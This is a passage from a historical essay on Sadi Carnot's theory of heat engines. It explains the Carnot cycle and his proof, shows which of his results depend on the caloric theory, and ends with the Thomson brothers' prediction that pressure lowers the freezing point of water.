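He compared this with a waterfall. The work that a waterfall can do depends on the quantity of water and the height of the fall, and a waterwheel uses up none of the water. Carnot thought that the work heat can do likewise depends on the quantity of caloric and on the difference in temperature, which he called "the height of its fall". The work done by falling water is exactly proportional to the height, but he did not know whether caloric does as much work in falling from 100 to 50 degrees as in falling from 50 to 0.

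The comparison is wrong on its main point, since an engine does use up some of the heat it takes in. This would have been hard to notice in 1824. Carnot reports that a very good engine of Watt's type raised 104,000 kilograms by one metre for each kilogram of coal. That is about one megajoule of work, while burning a kilogram of coal releases about 30 megajoules of heat. The engine therefore turned only about 3 per cent of the heat into work, and a much larger share escaped up the chimney and through the walls.

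The mistake also helped Carnot by leading him to include a cold body from the beginning, since on the caloric theory all the heat that enters an engine has to come out again. No engine that works in a repeating cycle can turn all its heat into work, but Norton points out that someone who started on the problem today, knowing that heat is energy, might suppose that the best engine would. Once physicists accepted that heat can turn into work, they needed a separate law, the second law of thermodynamics, to explain why an engine must still give out some of its heat.

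### Lazare Carnot's machines

Norton argues that Carnot took his approach from his father, Lazare Carnot, a mathematician, engineer and one of the leaders of the French Revolution. In 1783 Lazare published an essay on machines in general, which included levers, pulleys, winches, waterwheels and anything else that passes on motion. He looked for one rule to determine when any of them works best.

Lazare treated a machine as a collection of hard bodies that do not bounce. When such bodies collide, some of their *vis viva* disappears. If a blow changes the speed of a body of mass $m$ by an amount $U$, the loss is $mU^2$. Norton shows what happens if $N$ small blows replace the single large one. Each changes the speed by only $U/N$, so the total loss is

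$$N \times m\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^2 = \frac{mU^2}{N}$$

Changing a body's speed in ten equal small blows wastes a tenth as much energy as changing it in one large blow. Lazare Carnot's rule was therefore to avoid shocks and change speeds by imperceptible steps.

He also noticed that motions without shocks can run backwards. One of his examples was a winch with a large wheel and a narrow cylinder. A light weight hanging from the wheel balances a heavier weight hanging from the cylinder. As long as both cords stay taut, the winch can turn equally well in either direction.

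According to Norton, Sadi Carnot treated temperature much as his father, Lazare, had treated speed. A sudden flow of heat between a hot body and a cold one wastes work, as a collision does. The best engine avoids such flows and can run in reverse. Lazare also wrote that if the water driving a waterwheel gives up all its motion without any shock, "the form of the machine would be of little consequence". Sadi later reached the same conclusion about the substance inside an engine.

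The resemblance is close, but there is little direct evidence that Sadi was copying his father, whom he never mentions in the book. The historians Charles Gillispie and Raffaele Pisano take this omission as a possible sign that Lazare wrote much of the book, but a missing citation seems like weak evidence for that. Salvi and Schettino (2019), in *Sadi Carnot's Réflexions and the foundation of thermodynamics*, find the general case for Lazare's influence plausible but largely circumstantial.

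They think the evidence is firmer for Nicolas Clément, one of the two men who did the flask experiment described in the previous section. Carnot cites Clément three times and thanks him for access to an unpublished paper on steam engines. Clément had studied what happens when an engine shuts off its steam supply partway through the stroke and the steam already in the cylinder keeps expanding. James Watt, who introduced this practice, had treated the steam's temperature as roughly constant. Clément treated the expansion as adiabatic, and an adiabatic expansion is one of the four steps of Carnot's cycle. Carnot could well have learned this step from Clément and the general plan from his own father.

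### The Carnot cycle

Any difference in temperature can be used to produce work. Carnot inferred that when heat passes directly from a hot body to a colder one, the engine loses work that the heat could have done. He called this a "useless" flow of heat. It is like water that falls past a waterwheel without turning it.

An engine can avoid such losses only if its working substance never touches a body noticeably hotter or colder than itself. The substance must therefore change temperature in some other way. Compression warms air and expansion cools it, as Laplace had assumed in his theory of sound, so an engine can bring its air to the temperature of the next body before the two touch.

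Carnot imagined air in a cylinder with a piston, together with a hot body and a cold body that each stay at a constant temperature. The cycle has four steps:

1. The air touches the hot body and expands. It would cool as it expands, but heat from the hot body keeps its temperature constant.
2. The operator takes the hot body away, and the air goes on expanding with no heat entering or leaving. It cools until it is as cold as the cold body.
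3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It would warm up, but the cold body takes away the heat and keeps its temperature constant.
4. The operator takes the cold body away, and the piston goes on compressing the air until it is as hot as the hot body and has its original volume.

The table gives modern figures for one mole of air between 400 and 300 kelvin.

| Step | Temperature (K) | Volume (litres) | Heat absorbed (J) | Work done by the air (J) |
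|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expands, touching the hot body | 400 | 10 to 20 | 2,305 | 2,305 |
| 2. Expands alone | 400 to 300 | 20 to 41.1 | 0 | 2,080 |
| 3. Contracts, touching the cold body | 300 | 41.1 to 20.5 | −1,729 | −1,729 |
| 4. Contracts alone | 300 to 400 | 20.5 to 10 | 0 | −2,080 |
| Whole cycle | | | 576 | 576 |

The engine does more work than it uses because, at any given volume, the air is hotter while it expands than while it contracts, and so it pushes harder. Carnot gave this correct explanation himself. The air gives the cold body 576 joules less heat in step 3 than it took from the hot body in step 1, and this difference equals the engine's net work. Carnot wrongly believed that the two amounts of heat were equal.

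The cycle can run backwards because heat never crosses more than a tiny difference in temperature. In step 1, heat flows into the air because the air is very slightly cooler than the hot body. If the air were very slightly warmer, heat would flow the other way. An engine that runs the four steps in reverse uses work to take heat from the cold body and deliver heat to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

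Strictly speaking, no such engine is possible. Heat does not flow between bodies at the same temperature, and if their temperatures differ, the flow is not exactly reversible. Norton calls the idea of a reversible process contradictory for this reason. Carnot saw part of the difficulty and replied that the temperature difference can be as small as we please, like the small quantities neglected in calculus. Norton solves the problem by considering a series of possible engines that come closer and closer to the ideal. This is enough for Carnot's proof, which supposes that some rival engine outperforms the reversible one by a definite amount. A real engine that falls short of the ideal by less than that amount can replace the reversible one in the argument.

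A slow process is not necessarily reversible. A balloon with a pinhole may take hours to deflate, but the air inside stays at a higher pressure than the air outside, so no slight change in either pressure will make the balloon fill up again.

Salvi and Schettino point out how Carnot made sure that the air returned to its original state. He began his description partway through step 1, with the piston at a certain height. In step 3 he brought the piston back to that height, and in step 4 he compressed the air until it reached the temperature of the hot body. The air then expanded in contact with the hot body, as before. Carnot specified only volumes and temperatures, so the procedure works whatever heat is.

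Émile Clapeyron, the engineer who put Carnot's argument into equations in 1834, began at the start of step 1 instead. He then needed a rule for when to stop step 3, and he chose the point at which the air has given out as much heat as it took in. With the figures in the table, that rule would compress the air too far and end the cycle at 7.9 litres instead of 10. Clapeyron's version of the cycle, unlike Carnot's, depends on the conservation of heat.

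### The proof

Carnot gave his proof twice. The first version used steam, which raises a difficulty because the steam ends up as cold water. To start again, the boiler has to reheat that water by direct contact, a useless flow of heat that the engine cannot reverse. Carnot answered that the loss is negligible when the two temperatures are very close, and that one can handle a large difference by using a chain of intermediate bodies. He regarded the second version, which used air, as more rigorous because the air returns exactly to its original state.

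Suppose somebody claims to have an engine, A, that gets 30 units of work from 100 units of heat. Engine B uses Carnot's cycle between the same hot and cold bodies and gets 25 units of work from 100 units of heat, which is the true limit for bodies at 400 and 300 kelvin. Engine A may work in any way and need not be reversible.

A can now drive B backwards. When B runs forwards, it takes 100 units of heat from the hot body and does 25 units of work. When it runs backwards, it uses 25 units of work and returns 100 units of heat to the hot body. A provides 30 units of work, 5 more than B needs. On Carnot's assumptions, the changes are as follows.

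| | Heat gained by the hot body | Heat gained by the cold body | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, forwards | −100 | 100 | 30 |
| B, backwards | 100 | −100 | −25 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both bodies and the contents of both engines are back in their original states, but 5 units of work are left over, and the engines can produce another 5 every time they repeat the process. Carnot called this "an unlimited creation of motive power" and declared it inadmissible, so an engine like A cannot exist.

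The same argument shows that all reversible engines are equally efficient. If A and B are both reversible, either one can drive the other backwards, so neither can do more work than the other with the same heat. This holds even if A uses steam and B uses air.

The proof depends on the principle that work cannot come from nothing. Carnot realised that a critic might accept this for levers and pulleys but not for heat or electricity. In a note he replied that all attempts at perpetual motion had failed, and that even electric batteries run down. He also asked what heat and electricity could be except some kind of motion, which would have to obey the laws of mechanics. This is odd in a book based on the caloric theory, but the principle he was defending is true. Norton adds that Carnot needed only half of what later became the conservation of energy, since his proof would still hold if work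 could disappear.

### Where conservation of heat enters

The figures for the hot body do not depend on any theory of heat. We sized B to take 100 units from the hot body when it runs forwards. Because B is reversible, it gives 100 units back when it runs backwards.

Carnot's figures for the cold body, however, rely twice on the conservation of heat. He assumed that A gives the cold body 100 units, because he thought an engine gives out all the heat it takes in. He also assumed that B, running backwards, takes 100 units from the cold body, because it delivers 100 units to the hot one and he thought the work put into it adds no heat. If work can turn into heat and heat into work, both figures are wrong. The cold body then does not return to its original state, and the extra 5 units of work might have come from its heat, so it no longer follows that they came from nothing. Physicists had to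 repair this step of the proof around 1850.

Both figures depend on the assumption that heat is a state function, so that a body which returns to its original condition holds as much heat as before. Carnot acknowledged this assumption in a footnote, where he said that nobody had ever questioned it and that people had first accepted it without much thought and then confirmed it with the calorimeter. Those experiments, however, involved hardly any mechanical work.

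Carnot wrote in a footnote that "to deny it would be to overthrow the whole theory of heat." But he seemed somewhat uneasy about that theory. He added in the same footnote that its main principles needed careful examination, and he later rejected it in his private notes.

Carnot also assumed the conservation of heat when he imagined a chain of bodies at intermediate temperatures. On his theory, all the caloric that leaves one engine in the chain is available to the next. de Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, shows what this implies. Let $F(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be the work that a reversible engine does per unit of heat between temperatures $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If the same heat passes through two engines in turn, the work simply adds up:

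$$F(\theta_1, \theta_3) = F(\theta_1, \theta_2) + F(\theta_2, \theta_3)$$

This is possible only if $F$ is the difference between two values of a single function, $f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_2)$, much as the work done by a kilogram of falling water depends on the difference between two heights. The slope of $f$ at a given temperature is the work per unit of heat per degree when the temperature difference is very small. Physicists later called this slope Carnot's function and wrote it as μ.

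The sum is wrong because each engine passes on less heat than it receives. Suppose one engine works between 400 and 350 kelvin and a second between 350 and 300. The first receives 100 units of heat, turns 12.5 into work and passes on 87.5. The second turns 12.5 of those into work, for a total of 25. If the second had received the full 100 units, as Carnot supposed, it would have done 14.3 units of work, and the total would have been 26.8.

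### What Carnot concluded

Güémez, Fiolhais and Fiolhais (2002), in *Sadi Carnot on Carnot's theorem*, pick out three general propositions from the book:

1. Wherever there is a difference in temperature, it is possible to produce work.
2. The most work that one can get from heat by using steam in a reversible cycle is also the most that one can get by any other means.
3. The work that heat can do does not depend on the working substance. In Carnot's words, "its quantity is fixed solely by the temperatures of the bodies" between which the heat passes.

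The third proposition applies only to the best possible engines. Carnot added that each method must reach "the perfection of which it is susceptible", which means that bodies at noticeably different temperatures never touch. A badly made engine can fall short of the limit by any amount.

All three propositions are still true, although the third needs one clarification. Carnot thought that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, so he did not have to say which of the two he was measuring the work against. In the example above, the air does 576 joules of work, which is 25 per cent of the heat it takes in and 33 per cent of the heat it gives out. Both percentages depend only on the two temperatures, so the proposition holds either way. De Oliveira describes how the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, from 1850 onwards, rejected the claim that the two quantities are equal but kept the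 rule about temperatures, applying it to the heat taken in.

Carnot had proved that the limit depends on the two temperatures, but not how. An engineer could not use the proof to calculate the most work that a real engine could do between a boiler at 160 °C and a condenser at 40 °C. For that, Carnot needed measurements of air, steam and alcohol vapour. He simplified the calculations by taking temperatures one degree apart and leaving out the two adiabatic steps. Güémez and colleagues find this shortcut reasonable for steam and alcohol but not for air.

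## Which of Carnot's results are right, and over what range

Carnot had shown that two temperatures fix the most work an engine can get from a unit of heat, but he still had to find out how the work depends on them. Truesdell finds two assumptions about this in Carnot's book, a true one that physicists still use and a false one whose error is negligible when the temperatures are close together. Under the caloric theory the two assumptions are equivalent, so Carnot had no reason to distinguish them.

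### The general assumption and the special one

Carnot's general assumption is the one he argued for by letting one engine drive another backwards. The work $W$ of a Carnot cycle depends only on the heat $Q$ that it absorbs and on the temperatures $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the hot and cold bodies, and the rule is the same for every substance. Two identical engines side by side absorb twice the heat and do twice the work, so the work is proportional to the heat:

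$$W = F(\theta_1, \theta_2)\,Q$$

This leaves open how much heat the engine gives out.

The special assumption is the formula that the previous section derived from the general assumption and the conservation of heat:

$$W = [f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_2)]\,Q$$

Carnot never stated this assumption, but several of his results need it. Truesdell, building on work by Reech, proves the converse of that derivation, showing that the special assumption implies that heat is conserved, even without any mention of caloric.

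Suppose a reversible engine absorbs heat $Q_1$ at $\theta_1$ and gives out $Q_2$ at $\theta_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ may differ. A second engine absorbs exactly $Q_2$ at $\theta_2$ and works down to a slightly lower temperature $\theta_0$. Since the second engine takes in just what the first gives out, the pair is equivalent to one Carnot cycle that absorbs $Q_1$ at $\theta_1$ and works down to $\theta_0$. The work of that cycle is the sum of the work of the two engines. With the special assumption applied to all three, this means that

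$$[f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_0)]\,Q_1 = [f(\theta_1) - f(\theta_2)]\,Q_1 + [f(\theta_2) - f(\theta_0)]\,Q_2$$

Taking the first term on the right away from both sides leaves

$$[f(\theta_2) - f(\theta_0)]\,Q_1 = [f(\theta_2) - f(\theta_0)]\,Q_2$$

The bracket cannot be zero, because an engine can do work between any two different temperatures. Therefore $Q_1 = Q_2$.

In a real engine $Q_1$ is larger than $Q_2$, so the special assumption is false. Physicists like to say that Carnot knew the second law of thermodynamics before anyone knew the first, the conservation of energy. Truesdell objects that the rule Carnot calculated with contradicts the first law. If energy is conserved, a cycle that gives out all the heat it absorbs does no work. The objection is correct for the special assumption, but the general assumption is compatible with the first law.

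### When the temperatures are close

If the hot body is hotter than the cold one by only a tiny amount $\Delta\theta$, both assumptions reduce to the same formula:

$$W = \mu(\theta)\,\Delta\theta\,Q$$

Here μ is Carnot's function, introduced in the previous section as the slope of $f$. Under the general assumption, it is the rate at which $F$ grows as the hot body's temperature rises above the cold body's.

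Measuring the work of an engine that runs across a small temperature difference could not show whether heat is conserved, as Carnot assumed, or partly converted into work. An ideal engine between 1 °C and 0 °C converts 0.365 per cent of its heat into work, so for every 100 units of heat it takes in, it gives out 99.635, where Carnot's theory predicts 100. No calorimeter of the 1820s could have detected that difference in a working engine.

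The assumptions differ in what one can infer from measurements of μ at every temperature. On the special assumption, the work over a large temperature range is the sum of the work for each degree. The general assumption does not permit this sum, because it does not determine how much of the original heat remains at each stage. Finding that amount requires a further law relating heat to work.

### An equation that outlived caloric

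Carnot derived an equation that links the heat a body absorbs to the pressure it exerts by reasoning about tiny differences. Truesdell regards this equation as the central result of Carnot's book. Carnot worked it out only for gases, and Clapeyron was the first to extend it.

Take a body of gas through a Carnot cycle between $\theta + \Delta\theta$ and $\theta$. While it touches the hot body, it expands by a small volume $\Delta V$ and absorbs the heat $\Lambda\,\Delta V$, where Λ is the latent heat of expansion. By the general assumption, the work of the cycle is

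$$W = \mu\,\Delta\theta\,\Lambda\,\Delta V$$

One can also find the work from the pressures. At any given volume, the gas is hotter on the way out than on the way back by $\Delta\theta$, so it pushes harder by $(\partial p/\partial\theta)\,\Delta\theta$. On a graph of pressure against volume, the cycle is a thin parallelogram of that height and of width $\Delta V$, and its area is the work:

$$W = \frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta\,\Delta V$$

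The two expressions must be equal, and so

$$\mu\,\Lambda = \frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}$$

This derivation uses only the heat that the gas absorbs from the hot body, not the heat it gives out, so the result doesn't depend on whether the two are equal. The equation still holds without the caloric theory because it needs only the general assumption, the definition of Λ and the ordinary mechanics of a piston.

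It has several consequences for gases. By the ideal gas law, $\partial p/\partial\theta$ is $R/V$, which makes Λ equal to $R/\mu V$. Adding up the heat over an isothermal expansion from $V_1$ to $V_2$ gives

$$Q = \frac{R}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{V_2}{V_1}$$

A gas therefore absorbs as much heat in expanding from one litre to two as from two litres to four. Carnot stated that the heat grows in arithmetic progression when the volume grows in geometric progression. He also concluded that equal volumes of different gases, at the same temperature and pressure, absorb equal heat when they expand equally. Dulong later proposed this independently as an experimental law. In 1849 William Thomson, who still accepted Carnot's theory, considered Dulong's law a powerful confirmation of it. The law confirms the equation but is not evidence for caloric.

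Another consequence concerns specific heats. The relation $C_p = C_V + \Lambda V/T$ from the first section becomes

$$C_p - C_V = \frac{R}{\mu T}$$

For equal volumes of gas under the same conditions, the difference between the specific heats at constant pressure and at constant volume is the same whatever the gas. Taking the specific heat of air at constant pressure as 1, Carnot calculated a difference of 0.300; the modern figure is 0.286. He subtracted 0.300 from the measured specific heats of seven other gases to get their values at constant volume, which nobody could yet measure directly. For carbon dioxide he got 0.958 from 1.258, a ratio of 1.31, which is close to the modern value of about 1.30.

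The equation also applies to boiling liquids. When water turns to steam at a fixed temperature, the heat per unit of added volume is the latent heat of evaporation $L$ divided by the increase in volume from $v_l$ to $v_g$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = \frac{\mu L}{v_g - v_l}$$

This equation determines how steeply the pressure of steam rises with temperature. As de Oliveira notes, Clapeyron derived it from Carnot's theory in 1834, and physicists now call Clausius's modified version the Clausius–Clapeyron equation. In that version, μ has a known value.

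### Carnot's estimates

Carnot calculated μ from measurements of air, steam and alcohol vapour. His unit of work was 1,000 kilograms raised one metre, or 9,807 joules, and his unit of heat was what we call a kilocalorie, or 4,186 joules. He gave each result as the work obtained from 1,000 units of heat falling through one degree. Multiplying his figures by 0.00234 gives the fraction of the heat that becomes work.

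For air, Carnot imagined one kilogram at atmospheric pressure, working between bodies at 0 °C and 0.001 °C. He let the air expand by 1/116 + 1/267 of its volume. With this amount, he did not need to measure a latent heat of expansion. Air warms by one degree when it is suddenly compressed by 1/116 of its volume, and it expands by 1/267 when it warms by one degree at constant pressure. The heat absorbed in his isothermal expansion therefore equals the heat that warms the same air by one degree at constant pressure, which Delaroche and Bérard had measured as 0.267 kilocalories.

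The work comes from the difference in pressure. A kilogram of air fills 0.77 cubic metres, atmospheric pressure supports 10.40 metres of water, and a degree of warming at constant volume raises the pressure by 1/267. For a full degree, the work is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{116} + \frac{1}{267}\right) \times 0.77 \times \frac{10.40}{267} \approx 0.00037$$

in Carnot's units. Dividing by 0.267 and multiplying by 1,000, he obtained 1.395.

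A kilogram of water at 100 °C absorbs 550 kilocalories in becoming 1.70 cubic metres of steam. The pressure of steam at 100 °C exceeds its pressure at 99 °C by 0.36 metres of water. The work is 1.70 × 0.36, or about 0.611 units, which is 1.112 units per 1,000 kilocalories.

By the early 1850s physicists had established that $\mu = J/T$, where $J$ is the work equivalent of a unit of heat and $T$ is the absolute temperature. The last column of the table uses that formula.

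| Substance | Temperatures (°C) | Carnot's estimate | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 1 to 0 | 1.395 | 1.56 |
| Steam | 1 to 0 | 1.290 | 1.56 |
| Steam | 78 to 77 | 1.212 | 1.22 |
| Alcohol vapour | 78.7 to 77.7 | 1.230 | 1.21 |
| Steam | 100 to 99 | 1.112 | 1.14 |

Three of Carnot's five values are within 3 per cent of the modern value. The other two are too low by 10 and 17 per cent because of errors in his data. The specific heat of air is about 0.240, but Carnot used Delaroche and Bérard's figure of 0.267. With the right figure, his arithmetic gives 1.55. For steam at 100 °C, he used a latent heat of 550 instead of the correct 539, which explains most of the small shortfall.

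His worst estimate was for cold steam, for which he had no direct measurement of the latent heat. He relied on Clément and Desormes's rule that a given weight of steam always contains the same total heat. This gave a latent heat of 650 kilocalories per kilogram near 0 °C, but the correct value is about 597. The volume of cold steam that Güémez and colleagues reconstruct from his data is also about a tenth too small.

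Carnot's method for air is sound for the cycle he described. Güémez and colleagues think that he was lucky. When they recalculate his cycle with modern data, they find that only 0.00089 of the heat becomes work, against his 0.0033. But they let the air expand at constant pressure, so that it grows warmer than the hot body, whereas Carnot kept it at the temperature of the hot body throughout. They also count the heat needed to warm the air by a whole degree before each expansion. That heat would be large, but Carnot's two bodies were only a thousandth of a degree apart, so he was right to neglect the heat needed to warm the air between them.

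Truesdell thinks it is unsurprising that the caloric theory gives a good number here, because Carnot did not use the false part of the theory to get it. When Clapeyron repeated the calculation in algebra, he introduced a function for the total heat in the gas and then cancelled it out, so the result does not depend on assuming that such a function exists. The estimate for air does not even require μ to be the same for all substances.

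Carnot made several estimates to test whether μ is the same for different substances. Between 1 °C and 0 °C, the values for air and steam differ by about a thirteenth, which he thought the uncertainty of his data could explain. The values for alcohol and steam near 78 °C agree much more closely. Clapeyron later added figures for ether at 35.5 °C and turpentine at 156.8 °C, which come to 1.36 and 1.08 in Carnot's units. The modern values are 1.38 and 0.99.

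In his manuscript, Carnot wrote that his reasoning and calculations had put the law beyond doubt. He changed his mind before the book went to press, and in the printed version he called for new experiments and warned that the theory of heat behind the law did not seem entirely solid. He was right to doubt the theory, but the numbers supported the law, which turned out not to depend on that theory.

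### More work at low temperatures

Carnot asked whether heat does more work in falling from 100 to 50 degrees or from 50 to 0. He answered, correctly, that a fall at lower temperatures does more. An ideal engine turns 13.4 per cent of the heat it absorbs into work over the upper range and 15.5 per cent over the lower. His argument, however, used two false premises.

Carnot compared two ways to heat some air from 1 °C to 100 °C and also increase its volume. The air can be warmed first and then expand at 100 °C, or it can expand at 1 °C and then be warmed. Carnot assumed that both routes absorb the same total heat, because he took heat to be a state function. He also believed, from Delaroche and Bérard's experiments, that thin air needs more heat than dense air to warm by the same amount. On these assumptions, the route that expands first needs more heat for warming, so it must need less for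 expanding. He concluded that an expansion at 1 °C takes less heat than an equal expansion at 100 °C.

Carnot's intermediate conclusion, that a given expansion of a gas takes more heat at a higher temperature, is true. Doubling the volume of a mole of air takes about 1,580 joules of heat at 1 °C and 2,150 joules at 100 °C. The rest of the argument is sound. For a given expansion and a given small fall in temperature, the gas does the same work at either temperature, so it does more work per unit of heat at the lower temperature, where the expansion takes less heat.

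But the specific heat of air does not depend on its density, and the heat absorbed on the two routes differs by 570 joules, because air that expands at 100 °C pushes harder and does more work. Carnot pointed out that if the specific heat did not change with density, then by his argument the work would be the same at all temperatures. Better measurements would therefore have led him to the wrong answer, just as they would have led Laplace to Newton's value for the speed of sound.

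Carnot also derived a law for specific heats from the conservation of heat, but this law is false. It states that the specific heat of a gas rises by a fixed amount each time its volume doubles. He calibrated it with Delaroche and Bérard's figures and printed a table in which the specific heat of air is 1.840 at 1/1024 of an atmosphere, 1 at one atmosphere and 0.160 at 1,024 atmospheres. He suspected that these values changed too fast, and he noticed that within the next few entries the specific heat would fall to zero and then become negative.

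Carnot derived this law from a cycle with a temperature difference of only one degree, so a small difference does not guarantee that every conclusion is correct. Doubling the volume of a mole of air takes 5.8 joules more heat at 274 kelvin than at 273. In a one-degree cycle, those 5.8 joules become the net work. He thought that no heat was consumed, so he had to explain the extra heat another way, and he concluded that the expanded gas must give out more heat when it cools.

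In his estimates of μ, Carnot compared the work with all the heat absorbed, which was hundreds of times larger, so treating heat as conserved caused no significant error. For the specific heats, however, he compared two small differences in heat, and the work he left out was as large as the quantity he was trying to find.

### When the temperatures are far apart

A designer of steam engines needs the work over a hundred degrees or more. For that Carnot needed the function $f$, and he considered two candidates. If the specific heat of a gas does not depend on its volume, then on his theory $f$ is proportional to temperature and every degree of fall is worth the same. If the specific heat at constant volume does not depend on temperature, then

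$$f(t) = A\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{t}{B}\right)$$

where $t$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and $A$ and $B$ are constants. He leaned towards this second form but recommended it only for a moderate range of temperatures.

The logarithm was a very good guess. Its slope is $A/(B + t)$, which exactly equals the true value of μ, $J/T$, when $B$ is 273 and $A$ is $J$. Even so, the special assumption gives the wrong work over a large temperature range. With $f = J\ln T$, the predicted fraction of absorbed heat converted to work is $\ln(T_1/T_2)$, whereas the true fraction for an ideal engine is $1 - T_2/T_1$.

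| Hot body (°C) | Cold body (°C) | Caloric formula | True limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00365 | 0.00365 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0353 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.268 | 16% |
| 160 | 40 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.54 | 0.785 | 96% |

The fourth row uses the boiler and condenser temperatures that Carnot gave for a steam engine working at six atmospheres. The caloric formula overestimates this engine's work by about a sixth.

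One can calculate the excess by extending the previous section's chain of two engines to a great many, each with a tiny fall in temperature. Let $Q$ be the heat that reaches the engine at temperature $\theta$. That engine does work $\mu\,Q\,d\theta$, and the flow of heat shrinks by the equivalent amount:

$$J\,dQ = \mu\,Q\,d\theta$$

Let $x$ be the sum of $\mu\,d\theta/J$ over the whole range. The heat is multiplied by $e^{-x}$ on the way down, so the fraction that becomes work is $1 - e^{-x}$. The caloric formula gives $x$ instead, because it assumes that all the original heat passes through every engine. For a fall from 100 °C to 0 °C, $x$ is 0.312 and $1 - e^{-x}$ is 0.268. The last engine in the chain receives 73 per cent of the original heat. When $x$ is small, the caloric formula is too high by a fraction of about $x/2$, so the error over one degree is too small to notice.

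With the cold body at 0 °C, the caloric formula gives a value above 1 once the hot body is above about 470 °C, which means the engine does more work than the mechanical equivalent of the heat it absorbs. The caloric theory alone allows this, because it sets no fixed rate of exchange between heat and work. The contradiction arises when the theory is combined with Joule's later finding that friction turns work into heat at a fixed rate. An engine between 1,000 °C and 0 °C could then use part of its work to replace, by friction, all the heat it had taken from the hot body, and still have about a third of the work left over. Carnot had ruled out this kind of unlimited creation of work when he proved his limit.

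Carnot's practical advice is correct for any difference in temperature. He told engineers to take in heat at the highest temperature they could, $T_1$, give it out at the lowest, $T_2$, and let the steam cool by expanding. Raising $T_1$ or lowering $T_2$ increases the work in both the caloric formula and the correct one. He was also right that high-pressure steam is better because it is hotter, and that alcohol vapour has no advantage over steam between the same two temperatures.

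Near the end of the book, Carnot estimated how much work a kilogram of coal could do. He put the heat of burning carbon at 7,000 kilocalories and supposed a fall from 1,000 °C to 0 °C. If every degree of the fall produced as much work as the one between 100 °C and 99 °C, 1,000 kilocalories would yield 1,112 units of work. He knew that a degree produces less work at high temperatures, so he cut this to about half, 560, and multiplied by seven to get 3,920 units for the full 7,000 kilocalories.

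Carnot's estimate of the work a kilogram of coal could produce is nearly a third more than all the energy in the coal, which is 7,000 kilocalories, or about 2,990 of his units. The true limit for the temperature range he assumed is about 2,350. Carnot called his figure a very rough estimate and never committed to a form of $f$. He used the figure to show how much engines could still improve. The best engine he knew of, which drained a mine in Cornwall, had produced 195 units per kilogram of coal, and he concluded that it obtained a twentieth of the possible work. The correct fraction is about a twelfth.

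## The freezing point of ice and the replacement of caloric

Carnot's book attracted little notice, and he died in 1832. Most physicists who learned his theory over the next fifteen years learned it from Clapeyron's 1834 paper. Clapeyron, who still assumed that heat is conserved, drew the cycle as a closed curve on a graph of pressure against volume, with the area inside the curve equal to the work.

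William Thomson read Clapeyron's paper and in 1845 searched the Paris bookshops for Carnot's book without success. In 1848 he used Carnot's theory to define a temperature scale that would not depend on any particular thermometer. Carnot had shown that the work from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, so Thomson proposed to call two intervals of temperature equal if a unit of heat does equal work in falling through each. If the freezing and boiling points of water kept their values of 0 and 100, a body at 50 °C would be at about 54 on this scale. He assumed that the quantity of heat stays the same as it falls from one degree to the next.

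By January 1849 Thomson had obtained Carnot's book. In *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (1849) he presented the conservation of heat as Carnot's "fundamental axiom" and used Victor Regnault's new measurements of steam to calculate Carnot's function μ for every degree from 0 to 230 °C. His elder brother James, an engineer, used the value at the freezing point to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, which nobody had observed.

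### Ice and perpetual motion

William had concluded that one can freeze water already at 0 °C without doing any work. James began with this conclusion, which seemed impossible to him.

In William's argument, a cylinder of air at 0 °C is compressed while it touches a large lake, also at 0 °C. The compression takes work, and the air gives heat to the lake. The cylinder is then moved so that it touches a small quantity of water at 0 °C, and the air expands to its original volume, drawing heat from the water, which freezes. Since the air was at the same temperature both times, it returns all the work that went into compressing it. Heat has passed from the small quantity of water to the lake with no net work done. This agrees with Carnot's theory, in which heat does work only by falling to a lower temperature, so moving it between two bodies at the same temperature requires no work.

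In *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849), James Thomson objected that water expands when it freezes. If the water is in its own cylinder, the ice can do work by pushing a piston against a resistance. The lake can then melt the ice and the process can repeat, so the brothers seemed to have a machine that produced work from nothing.

James resolved the difficulty by concluding that water under pressure must freeze below 0 °C. The air that freezes the water must then be slightly colder while it expands than while it was compressed. Colder air exerts less pressure, so it does less work as it expands than was done to compress it, and the difference accounts for the work that the ice does.

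### The ice engine

To calculate how far the freezing point falls, James imagined a Carnot cycle with ice and water in place of air:

1. A cylinder of ice touches a lake at 0 °C. The operator pushes the piston in at ordinary atmospheric pressure until a cubic foot of water has melted from the ice. The melting absorbs heat from the lake.
2. The operator takes the cylinder away from the lake and presses a little harder. The temperature of the ice and water falls to the new freezing point, $-t$.
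3. The cylinder touches a second lake at $-t$. The water freezes, gives its heat to this colder lake and drives the piston out against the higher pressure.
4. The operator takes the cylinder away again and lets the pressure drop to its original value, and the ice returns to 0 °C.

Since 1.087 cubic feet of ice melt into one cubic foot of water, the piston sweeps out 0.087 cubic feet in each direction. If the pressure is $p$ pounds per square foot higher on the way out, the engine does $0.087\,p$ foot-pounds of work in each cycle.

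Carnot's theory gives the same work in another way. Melting a cubic foot of water from ice takes 4,925 units of heat, where a unit warms a pound of water by 1 °C. According to William's figures, each unit does 4.97 foot-pounds of work in falling through one degree near the freezing point. Therefore

$$4925 \times 4.97 \times t = 0.087\,p$$

and $t = 0.00000355\,p$. One atmosphere is about 2,120 pounds per square foot, so each additional atmosphere should lower the freezing point by 0.0075 °C.

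The modern value is also about 0.0075. James was slightly lucky to match it, because his figures for the expansion of freezing water and for the work were both about 4 per cent too low, and the errors cancel.

The value of 4.97 came from experiments on steam. James could apply it to ice only because Carnot had argued that μ is the same for all substances, so measuring the freezing point would test that argument.

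### William Thomson's measurements

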